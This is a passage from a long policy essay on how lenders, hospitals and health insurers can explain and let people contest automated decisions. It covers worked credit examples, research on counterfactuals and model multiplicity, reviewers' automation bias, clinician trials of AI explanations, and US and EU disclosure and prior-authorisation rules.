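| Letter | Challenge wrong refusals | Challenge correct refusals | Net detection | Say they are satisfied |
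|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present letter | 50% | 20% | 30 | 55% |
| Letter A | 62% | 20% | 42 | 56% |
| Letter B | 41% | 11% | 30 | 72% |
| Letter C | 62% | 32% | 30 | 50% |

Letter A helps people, although they like it only slightly more than the current letter. Letter B only reassures them, so it would reduce complaints and do well in a customer survey, but more people would accept a wrong refusal. Letter C makes people more suspicious of every refusal, right or wrong. A lender that counted only challenges to wrong refusals would therefore think letter C was as good as letter A.

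A further check is to give some participants a letter with the reasons from somebody else's case, and tell them about the swap afterwards. If participants rate these letters as clear and fair as true ones, the ratings reflect the letter's tone rather than its content. The deployer should then ignore the ratings when choosing between versions.

Once the new letter is in use, the deployer should take a random sample of refusals that nobody challenged and check the records by hand. Complaints could fall because the lender is making fewer mistakes or because applicants are missing more of them, and only a check of the unchallenged cases can show which.

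## Handling a challenge to a decision

Suppose the invented lender's file on the refused applicant leaves out a second job that pays €25,000, so it shows an income of €30,000 instead of €55,000. Correcting the income alone raises the score from 500 to 600, which is enough for the loan, so the refusal was a mistake. The true score is about 636, because the applicant's debts of €12,000 are 22 per cent of the corrected income, not 40 per cent.

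The lender's explanation may not reveal the mistake. Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant fell short mainly on the debt ratio and the missed payment. A letter that gives those two reasons would not lead the applicant to check the income. A counterfactual can also mislead. If the lender writes "you need to earn €18,000 more", an applicant who earns €55,000 will think they need €73,000. "An income of €48,000 instead of €30,000" would expose the mistake, but only because it includes the income on file.

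### What an explanation can prove

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what an applicant would have to show before a lender should, by its own standards, reverse a decision. They distinguish four levels of error, listed from the strongest ground for a challenge to the weakest. As before, p(x) is the true chance of repayment, p̂(x̃) is the model's estimate from the recorded facts, and t is the lender's threshold.

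| Error | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The decision doesn't match what would have happened | Refused, but y = 1 (would repay) | The lender refuses someone who would have repaid |
| The decision doesn't match the true facts | p̂(x̃) and p(x) are on opposite sides of t | The lender refuses someone whose true facts put them above the threshold |
| The model decides a similar case wrongly | For some z near x̃, p̂(z) and p(z) are on opposite sides of t | The lender wrongly approves someone much like the applicant |
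| The model's estimate is wrong for a similar case | For some z near x̃, p̂(z) ≠ p(z) | The model gives a similar person a 60 per cent chance when it is 70 |

Only the top two levels concern the decision in the applicant's own case. Freiesleben and colleagues show that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors (which explains a decision with a short rule) establish only the bottom two levels, even if the applicant combines them with sound common sense.

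In one of their examples, a model trained on German credit data refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved a request for 1,382. According to LIME, too, asking for more improved this person's chances. Any borrower can see that something is wrong, but not which decision is the mistake. The example is extreme. The researchers picked the closest counterfactual among all the refused applicants, and their model was less accurate (68 per cent) than approving everyone would have been (70 per cent).

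A slightly altered version of one of their counterexamples shows why the oddity proves so little. Let x be a single feature between 0 and 1, and let a person's true chance of repaying be x itself. The threshold is 0.5, so the lender should approve only people above 0.5. Its model is badly wrong:

p̂(x) = 2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise

This model approves everyone whose true chance of repaying is between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. In the counterfactual, an applicant at 0.26 would get an estimate of 0.52 and the loan. The first applicant correctly objects that two such similar people should get the same decision. But both true chances are too low for a loan, so the lender should correct the error by refusing the second applicant too.

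LIME has the same weakness. Around 0.60, the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true chance goes up. The model still makes the right decision for everyone between 0.50 and 0.70.

An odd explanation is still useful at the start of a challenge. Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to trigger a review, and if a model counts borrowing more in an applicant's favor, that is a good reason for a person to look at the file. The applicant usually needs other evidence to get the decision reversed.

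### Evidence that justifies a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is evidence that the data were wrong. If the model approves the applicant once the data are corrected, the lender can't defend the refusal without doubting the model it relies on. Payslips from the second job are enough to win this challenge.

A challenge may also raise a relevant fact that the model never considered. For example, a student whose essay was flagged by cheating-detection software might produce dated drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the decision-maker estimates the chances perfectly both with and without them. For a plain count of errors, this holds only when the decision threshold is one half. A lender with a stricter threshold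 has to weight each error by its cost. Real lenders also have no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to argue for its importance and a person has to judge it. Applicants will naturally submit only evidence that helps them, which is a reason to check it but not to refuse to read it.

The least familiar kind of evidence comes from other models. A developer who retrains a model on a different sample of the same data, or with different settings, often gets one that is about as accurate overall but decides some cases differently. This is known as model multiplicity. For one person, the extent of the disagreement is

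conflict ratio = smaller of (models that approve, models that refuse) / all models

Suppose the lender's developer trains 200 equally good models, and 60 of them (a ratio of 0.30) would approve an applicant. At least 30 per cent of the models are wrong about this person, because 140 are wrong if approval is correct and 60 are wrong if refusal is correct. So if the recorded facts are right and the lender has no reason to prefer its own model to the others, there is at least a 30 per cent chance that its model is wrong about this applicant.

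Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell people this ratio. It supports a review more strongly than a reversal, because most of the models in this example would still refuse the applicant, and the ratio would be the same if 140 of the 200 had approved. A ratio near 0.5 means that the models can't settle the case, so a person should decide it on other evidence. If most of the models would approve the applicant, the lender can hardly justify relying on the one that refused.

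The ratio is practical to calculate. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, found that a few hundred models are often enough if the developer varies the training data as well as the settings. With fixed training data, the models were too alike to reveal much of the disagreement. The researchers argue that the AI Act requires developers to report how well a system performs for specific persons, and that the ratio is one way to do this. They also suggest giving deployers a tool to calculate it for each case, though they acknowledge that this goes beyond deployers' present duties.

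Estimates can easily exaggerate how common such conflicts are. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 500 models on data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and found at least one conflicting prediction for 48 per cent of people. But this figure includes people for whom only one model differed from the rest. In two of their other experiments, they accepted models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best, which few lenders would consider equally good. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the problem may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because many different models make largely the same predictions.

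### Which errors a counterfactual can reveal

Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination. In an example from Huang and Grote, an employer rejects Kenji, who would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The extra year may be the smaller change, but Huang and Grote argue that Kenji can rely on the counterfactual about race, even if race was not the main reason for the rejection.

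Finding the right counterfactual is difficult. A model might reject a woman of colour and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same CV. To discover this, someone has to test changing both features together. Three sensitive features give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

A counterfactual can sometimes show that a generally sound pattern doesn't fit a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that puts Yaojun at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that has left him with too much iron. This gives him good grounds to challenge the prediction, but he can see them only if he knows enough about diet, iron and fatigue.

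Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find wrong data. If a bank has recorded someone's debt ratio incorrectly, only a counterfactual about that ratio is likely to expose the mistake, and the bank can't know to send that one. Huang and Grote recommend asking people to confirm their records instead. In the British regulator's experiment with credit letters, more than nine in ten people challenged a refusal when they could compare the wrong record with the true facts.

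### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose letting affected people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a caseworker. They compare the caseworker to a doctor treating an unexplained headache. The patient knows how they live but not which of their habits matter, so the doctor has to ask the right questions.

The refused applicant could first enter the true income and debt ratio and learn that the lender would have approved the loan. The applicant could then enter the recorded income with no missed payment, and learn that the lender would still have refused. The applicant would then know to look for payslips before spending weeks on a dispute with the credit bureau.

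Every answer also reveals something about the model. The lender's formula contains four numbers (500, 4, 2 and 40), so an outsider who knew its form could work out all of them from four well-chosen queries that return scores. Yes-or-no answers reveal much less, but someone could still find the income they need to within €1,000 by halving a €64,000 range six times. Complex models take more queries to copy, but people can pool their answers. Huang and Grote warn that outsiders might also infer private information from the answers, and the techniques that prevent this require a cap on the number of queries.

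They also worry that applicants will game the system, especially since well-off people can adjust their applications more easily. In lending this is a modest risk, because applicants still have to prove what they earn and owe. It is more serious when an employer uses a model to screen CVs, because applicants could try different wordings until one passed.

A reasonable compromise is for the lender to offer about ten queries with yes-or-no answers after a refusal. People should be able to vary any feature the model uses, including ones they can't change, such as age, because those are the ones that can reveal discrimination. Showing people their records is a cheaper and more reliable way to find mistakes in the file than offering queries.

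### Should the law require a justification?

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that technical explanations alone leave consumers with a "regulatory fiction", in which the deployer formally complies but the consumer learns nothing they can use. Górski wants the right to explanation to include a legal justification that sets out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and the reasoning that connects them to the decision. The textual basis is the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires an explanation to cover the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic.

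The argument relies on a distinction between how someone reaches a decision and how they defend it. Nobody expects a judge to describe the brain activity behind a judgment. A judge may rely on an expert witness, but under Polish law can't justify a judgment merely by saying that the expert had decided. Górski thinks a bank should similarly have to give its own reasons when it relies on a credit bureau's score.

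This would help the refused applicant, because a lender required to state the facts of the case would have to write down the income of €30,000. It would also stop the lender from blaming the bureau. The comparison is weak because a higher court can test a judge's reasons against the law and the evidence, while a lender's letter comes with no such check. The applicant therefore still needs a faithful explanation alongside the justification. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules, but those rules would also have to check each reason against the actual decision.

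### From complaint to reply

When a lender refuses an application, it should send the applicant the facts it used and the source of each, so that the applicant can see whether there is anything to challenge without first requesting them. If the lender believes that some of this material is a trade secret, European law leaves a regulator or court to decide whether the applicant may see it. The applicant should be able to correct a fact, add a missing one or object to the rule the lender applied without working out which legal category the complaint belongs to.

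When the lender accepts a correction, it has to recalculate every figure that depends on the corrected one. Here, changing the income without changing the debt ratio would give 600 instead of 636. With a slightly smaller correction, the same omission could leave a deserving applicant below the cutoff. The lender also needs to correct the source of the mistake. Otherwise, if the mistake came from a credit bureau's file, the next lender will repeat it.

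If the correction doesn't settle the matter, the case should go to a reviewer who didn't make the original decision, can see the whole file and can approve the loan without asking permission. The reviewer also needs enough time to ring an employer or read a contract. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed has a strong reason not to use the authority to approve the loan.

The reply should answer the points the applicant raised. For this applicant it could read:

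> We have changed our decision and approved your loan. Our records left out your second job. With your full income of €55,000, your debts are 22 per cent of your income and your score is 636. The missed payment still counts against you. If it is not yours, you can dispute it with Example Credit Bureau.

Reasons also matter when the lender upholds a refusal, because they show the applicant what to dispute next. They also have value in themselves. *Enabling contestation* (2026), a dissertation on AI in the courts, identifies theories of justice in which a chance to contest a decision respects a person's dignity as well as correcting errors.

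Finally, the lender should record what the applicant challenged, what the reviewer checked, the outcome and the cause of any error. If the application form had room for only one employer, for example, everyone with two jobs may have the wrong score, including the many people who never complained. The lender should find them and reassess their applications. In health insurance, too, few people appeal, so correcting only the appealed cases would leave most errors in place.

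### Do reviewers correct the system or defer to it?

People often give too much weight to a computer's advice, which researchers call automation bias. The strength of the effect depends on who is reviewing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used people recruited online, or tasks outside the participants' expertise. The evidence was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work.

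Expertise doesn't guarantee that reviewers will notice a biased system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's advice. The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether the AI was fair or discriminatory, so they often rejected advice but were no more likely to do so when it was biased. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, adds that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions without eliminating it. Fixing the model therefore reduced bias in a way that adding a human reviewer did not.

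The best evidence that people can judge independently of an algorithm's score comes from a selective American university. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two similarly accurate models that predicted admission on a scale from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of the 19,545 applications. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

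That is encouraging, but the margin of error runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so a higher score could still have increased someone's chances by a quarter. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the scores as a cut-off, so their position was very different from that of a bank reviewer who sees little except a score and a refusal.

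A decision-maker who agrees with an AI's recommendation hasn't necessarily deferred to it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports an experiment in which judges followed a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, 70 per cent of the time. They may have reached many of the same conclusions without it. Lee and colleagues describe a trial in which showing judges the same tool had little overall effect on their decisions. In a laboratory study covered in *Man and machine*, advice changed only 7 per cent of participants' predictions.

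Reviewers can also do harm when they overrule an algorithm. Lee and colleagues compare two places where officials could overrule a risk score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation, but the workers who screened child welfare calls reduced it to 9 per cent. In Kentucky, judges replaced recommended bail terms with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. A lender should therefore check which applicants benefit when its reviewers change a result, as well as how often they change it.

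Small obstacles can discourage reviewers from making corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to fix an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Lenders often require a written reason to overrule the system's decision but only a click to confirm it. Requiring a short reason for both would remove that imbalance.

### Signs of a token review

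A lender's own records usually show whether its reviews are genuine. In a token review, the reviewer closes a long file in a minute or two, never asks for a document, and sends a reply that repeats the original letter whatever the applicant wrote. A lack of real human involvement can be expensive, as the Dutch regulator's fine on Uber shows.

A low reversal rate can mean that the original decisions were good or that reviewers are missing errors. The lender can compare it with the error rate in a sample of unchallenged refusals. If 8 per cent of those refusals were wrong but reviewers reverse only 1 per cent of the challenged ones, the reviewers are probably missing errors, since people with a good case should be more likely to complain. A very high reversal rate may mean that the first decisions are poor, or that reviewers give in to whoever persists.

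The lender can measure how much its reviewers defer to the system by hiding the system's score and the original decision from a random half of them. Suppose reviewers who see the refusal uphold it in 95 per cent of cases, while those who decide from the file alone would refuse 75 per cent. The 20-point difference is the effect of knowing what the system decided. To find out which group is right, the lender can add some files with known mistakes, such as a missing second job, and count how many each group catches.

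## Explaining medical and health insurance decisions

The case against requiring explanations is strongest in medicine. A patient can rarely show that software has misread a scan, whereas a loan applicant can dispute a lender's mistake with a payslip. A doctor who wrongly overrules the software may also miss a cancer. The case is much weaker when a health insurer uses AI to decide whether to pay for treatment, because the insurer saves money by refusing.

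### The case for accuracy first

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should trust an AI system because tests have shown that it works, even if no one can explain its results. Doctors already do this with drugs. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilizes people's moods.

Treatments based on plausible but false explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the disease from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. The ethicist Alex John London therefore wants hospitals to use each AI system only for the task on which it has proved accurate, after trials that compare it with ordinary care and measure patients' health. He also wants hospitals to keep auditing the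 system, since patients and treatments change. If a hospital chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain, some patients would go undiagnosed.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and two co-authors reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by examining the explanations themselves. The usual explanation for an X-ray result is a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the model's output. If the map highlights the lower left lung, the doctor can't tell whether the model responded to fluid, the outline of the heart or a mark on the image. Günther and colleagues quote Ghassemi's point that such a method "relies on humans to decide what a given explanation might mean". A doctor who already suspects pneumonia will probably take the map as confirmation. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model, but think that explanations falsely reassure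 doctors about individual patients.

### What a good average can hide

Accuracy tests can miss dangerous mistakes. Researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model, a readable list of rules, treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. This was true of the records, because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have discharged people in great danger. A more accurate neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and its predictions would have scored as correct in a test on past records.

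London replies that the model correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. That is true, but someone has to notice the difference, and here the researchers noticed it by reading the rules. A trial could also have revealed the danger, though perhaps only after patients had been harmed.

Trials also say little about patients unlike those who took part. Suppose a system is right for 70 per cent of a group that makes up 4 per cent of patients, and for 96 per cent of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is

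0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.70 ≈ 0.95

A hospital that sees only a model's overall accuracy, such as 95 per cent, won't know if the model is less accurate for a particular group of patients. The developer can publish separate figures for each group, but there may be too few patients with a rare combination of conditions to test the model on. A one-line reason for a decision can be enough to alert a doctor to a possible error that no accuracy figure would reveal. For example, a model might rate someone's kidneys as healthy mainly because of a low level of creatinine, a waste product that muscles make. If the patient has lost a leg, a doctor who sees this reason will know that the low level may only reflect having less muscle.

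Informed consent is a weaker argument for explaining AI decisions than it appears. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* lists it among the main legal reasons for explainability. But patients can validly consent to lithium without knowing how it works, as long as they know the benefits, risks and alternatives. By the same standard, a patient needs to know that AI played a part, how often it is wrong for people like them, and what else the doctor could do.

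Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer the charge that preferring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice". A system helps patients only through what doctors and patients do with its output, so a very accurate one that they misread or ignore may save fewer lives than a slightly less accurate one that they understand. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even an approximate explanation can make doctors working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Blackman's 2025 review finds a compelling case against unexplainable algorithms that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Trials can measure how much an explanation helps a doctor.

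### Trials with clinicians

In the best-known trial, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians nine written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. In other cases they saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model or from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell from 73 per cent.

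| What the clinicians saw | Accurate model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and heat map | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The heat maps highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the disease, which should have exposed the biased models. But the heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could have this kind of bias, so training might improve the result.

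Later trials suggest that the form of the explanation matters. Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) had 220 doctors read chest X-rays with advice that they believed came from AI. Some saw the suspicious area marked on the image, and others saw a more general account of how the system reached its conclusions. When the advice was correct, doctors who saw the marked area were right 92.8 per cent of the time, against 85.3 per cent for the others. Marking the area did not help when the advice was wrong, as doctors who saw it were right 23.6 per cent of the time, against 26.1 per cent for the others.

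Tirtha Chanda and colleagues tested AI explanations that use dermatologists' own terms, such as an irregular border in a particular part of a mole. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and harmless moles that a doctor identifies correctly. In their 2024 trial, 116 dermatologists scored 66.2 per cent alone, 72.3 per cent with AI and 73.2 per cent with AI and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was too small to rule out chance, although the doctors felt more confident. In a 2025 trial with 76 dermatologists and 16 images, however, explanations raised balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over AI alone.

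Language models write fluent reasons by default, so trials of their errors are more relevant to current practice than heat maps are. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases and advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training in AI. Doctors who received sound advice scored 85 per cent on average, while those who received deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73 per cent. The training therefore didn't fully protect doctors from the errors, but the trial can't show whether the reasons made the errors more convincing, because no group received answers without reasons.

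Across these trials, good explanations added about one to three points when the AI was right, and doctors still followed much of its bad advice. This supports London's view of where a hospital should spend its money first. However, none of the trials included many cases of unusual conditions, where an explanation should help most, and all used test cases instead of patients whom the doctor could examine.

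### What hospitals can find out about their software

Since January 2025, federally certified health record software in the United States has had to offer a label, or model card, for its predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts. The label covers 31 facts, including who built and funded the tool, which patients it suits, the data behind it, its known risks and how well it performed in tests. When the rule appeared, Healthcare Dive reported that only a limited set of users would have access to the label, so patients never had a right to see it.

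The labels are about to become voluntary. On 26 October 2026, ONC, the federal office for health information technology, finished a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. Nonalgorithmic's essay on the consequences for hospitals, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), reports that from 28 December the rule removes both the requirement to provide the 31 facts and developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. The proposed rule would have cut 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, according to the law firm Reed Smith, but Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that the final rule cut 14. ONC therefore dropped the label requirement even though it kept many of the others it had planned to remove.

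ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for other regulators. It expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but that sum also covers many requirements unrelated to AI. Most people who commented on the labels wanted to keep them. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams who buy software and check its safety, and that clinicians' lack of interest is weak evidence of whether those teams used the labels. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, though a small rural hospital may lack the bargaining power that lets a large hospital group get them.

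The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some medical AI as devices. A 2016 federal law exempts software that advises doctors if it meets several conditions. For instance, it must not analyse medical images, and doctors must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. The review condition gives developers an incentive to show how their software reaches its recommendations. For AI that does count as a device, the FDA published transparency principles with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024. These advise developers to describe a device's purpose, performance, limits and, where possible, its logic, in terms that suit the reader, who may be a patient. The principles are non-binding guidance.

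### What patients must be told

A few American states require doctors or hospitals to tell patients when they use AI. Since January 2026, Texas has required health care providers to disclose the use of an AI system in a patient's care, normally no later than the day of treatment. A narrower California law, in force since January 2025, requires hospitals and clinics to label messages about a patient's health written by generative AI and to say how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Neither law requires anyone to tell the patient how accurate the system is or why it gave its result.

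The EU's AI Act concentrates on the companies that make AI for medical devices and the hospitals that use it. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) applies the Act to a tool that predicts how much longer each patient will need intensive care. When the unit is full, staff use the predictions to choose who can move to another ward. If the tool counts as high-risk, its maker must give the hospital enough information to interpret the output, and the hospital must assign trained people with authority to oversee it. Hummel and colleagues point out that the Act barely addresses what the clinicians who make the decisions need.

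The EU's AI Act gives most patients little right to an explanation. Article 86 provides that right for the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage, pricing of health insurance and public bodies' decisions on who is eligible for health care. It does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. A patient whose tumour such a device missed may therefore have no right to an explanation, even though someone refused publicly funded care because of an AI system may have one. The Act's duties for AI in medical devices don't start until August 2028, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed leaving most of them to the separate law on medical devices.

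### When the insurer decides

A doctor and a patient usually want the same thing from a diagnosis, but an insurer has a financial reason to deny payment. When an insurer denies a claim, the patient cannot easily tell whether it did so on medical grounds or to save money.

The leading American case concerns nH Predict, software that compares a patient with past patients to estimate how long they will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two people who had died sued UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer. They alleged that the company used the estimates to cut off payment for nursing homes against doctors' advice, and refused to show patients the software's reports, saying they were proprietary. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps to plan care.

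In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal law on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, overrides them. The judge let the families pursue the claim that UnitedHealth broke its contract, since its policy documents stated that clinical staff and doctors would decide. The case therefore depends on what people at the company did with the estimates, which an explanation of the estimate alone would not settle. Such an explanation might show that similar patients went home after 17 days, but it would not establish whether this patient can climb the stairs at home.

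A California law that took effect in January 2025 allows only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Insurers may use AI in the process, but the tool must use the patient's own history and condition and may not rely only on data about groups. The law doesn't cover everyone in California, because federal law limits what states can require of private Medicare plans and of employers that pay for their staff's care directly. However, similar federal rules have required private Medicare plans since 2024 to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a qualified professional review any refusal on medical grounds.

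A rule requiring a clinician to make the decision doesn't set a minimum review time, so a token review may still satisfy it. Since January 2026, another federal rule has required many insurers to give a specific reason when they refuse to approve care in advance, which at least lets the patient's doctor check that reason.

### How many people appeal

Patients rarely challenge these refusals, but most challenges succeed. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research group KFF, reports that private Medicare plans refused just under 8 per cent of requests, or about 4 million. Patients or their doctors appealed fewer than one refusal in eight, and about four in five appeals overturned the refusal at least partly. For 2025, 710 WOR's *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026)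 reports KFF's finding that insurers refused 12 to 18 per cent of standard requests across three kinds of plan. That range excludes urgent requests, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2024 figure.

People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so a four-in-five success rate on appeal does not mean that four in five refusals are wrong. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends a missing document, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable given what the insurer had on file. Both limitations apply to the 90 per cent error rate that families suing UnitedHealth alleged using a similar argument.

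*2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics*, from the insurer Select Health, reports that the company refused 2,461 of 42,983 non-urgent requests. It decided 152 appeals and approved 147 of them. The share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 6 per cent, if every refusal that nobody appealed was right, to almost 100 per cent, if all of those were wrong. Only a check of a random sample of the 2,309 refusals that weren't appealed could narrow this range, and insurers don't have to publish one.

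### Medicare's experiment with AI

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, used to require advance approval for very few services. In six states, a pilot called WISeR has required it since January 2026 for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain. Private companies use AI to review the requests. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, these companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. A clinician must review every refusal, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

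That penalty is weak if few people appeal. Let a be the chance that a patient appeals a wrong refusal, and w the chance of winning. On average the company keeps this share of its fee:

1 − a × w

If patients appeal one in eight refusals and win four in five of those appeals, roughly the rates in private Medicare plans, the company keeps 90 per cent of its pay from refusals. Patients in the pilot may appeal more often, and companies with poor quality scores also lose some pay, but the basic incentive is still to refuse.

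The digital-rights group EFF notes that little is known about the AI these companies use. Much of what the public does know comes from EFF's lawsuit for the government's records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the first thousand or so pages as showing widespread delays and refusals, along with reports of harm to patients. Hanson reports that a second batch, which appeared on 27 October, shows Medicare's managers challenging four of the six companies within three months of the launch. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the permitted three. Doctors in Washington State had received blank or incomplete letters, and the Arizona company had sent no letters at all, which would leave its patients unable to use any right to an explanation.

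The companies mostly blamed a rushed start, and the Arizona company said its medical reviews were unaffected. As Hanson says, the letters don't prove that anyone lost care they needed. But they are consistent with a survey of Washington hospitals, cited by the Office of Senator Cantwell, in which approvals that used to take about two weeks took four to eight. Federal officials defend advance approval as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

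Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62 per cent of requests in Texas, and that the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed the rest. If so, clinicians approved 58 per cent of the requests that the software did not (22 of every 38). PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes the 62 per cent more cautiously, as the share approved on first submission. Either way, human review changed the result for many patients, and the figures don't show how many of the remaining 16 per cent should also have been approved. In June 2026 members of Congress asked Medicare for each state's refusal and appeal rates, in a letter published by the Office of Representative DelBene (2026). The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031 unless Congress stops it.

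### A diagnosis and a denial

A patient with a diagnosis mainly needs to know how far to trust it and what to do next. Suppose software screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. It finds 90 of the cancers, and wrongly flags 8 per cent of the 9,900 healthy people, which is 792. Of the 882 people it flags, only 90 have cancer, about one in ten. A heat map would not tell a frightened patient this, so the doctor could say:

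> The software marked an area on your scan. Only about 1 in 10 people with this result have cancer, so we need a second test to find out. A radiologist has also looked at the scan and agrees that we should do one.

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay needs a much more exact account of the decision, because they may have to prove it wrong.

| | Diagnosis | Denial of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the result is wrong for people like the patient | Useful to regulators, but no answer to this refusal |
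| Reasons | Helpful when the patient's case is unusual | The rule, and the fact that failed to meet it |
| Human role | Whether a doctor checked the result | Who decided, what they read, and whether anyone profits from a refusal |
| Next step | A second test or opinion | How to send evidence and appeal, and by when |

For someone whose private Medicare plan stops paying for a nursing home, the letter could read:

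> We will not pay for your nursing home after 12 March. Your plan covers this care while you need skilled nursing or therapy every day. Your therapist wrote in a note on 8 March that you can walk and climb stairs without help, and we found no other need for daily skilled care. Software estimated that you would need 17 days. Dr Example read your full record and made the decision. If the note is wrong or your condition has changed, your therapist can write to us. The next page explains how to appeal before your cover ends.

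If the patient has never managed the stairs, they and the therapist can see at once which sentence to dispute.
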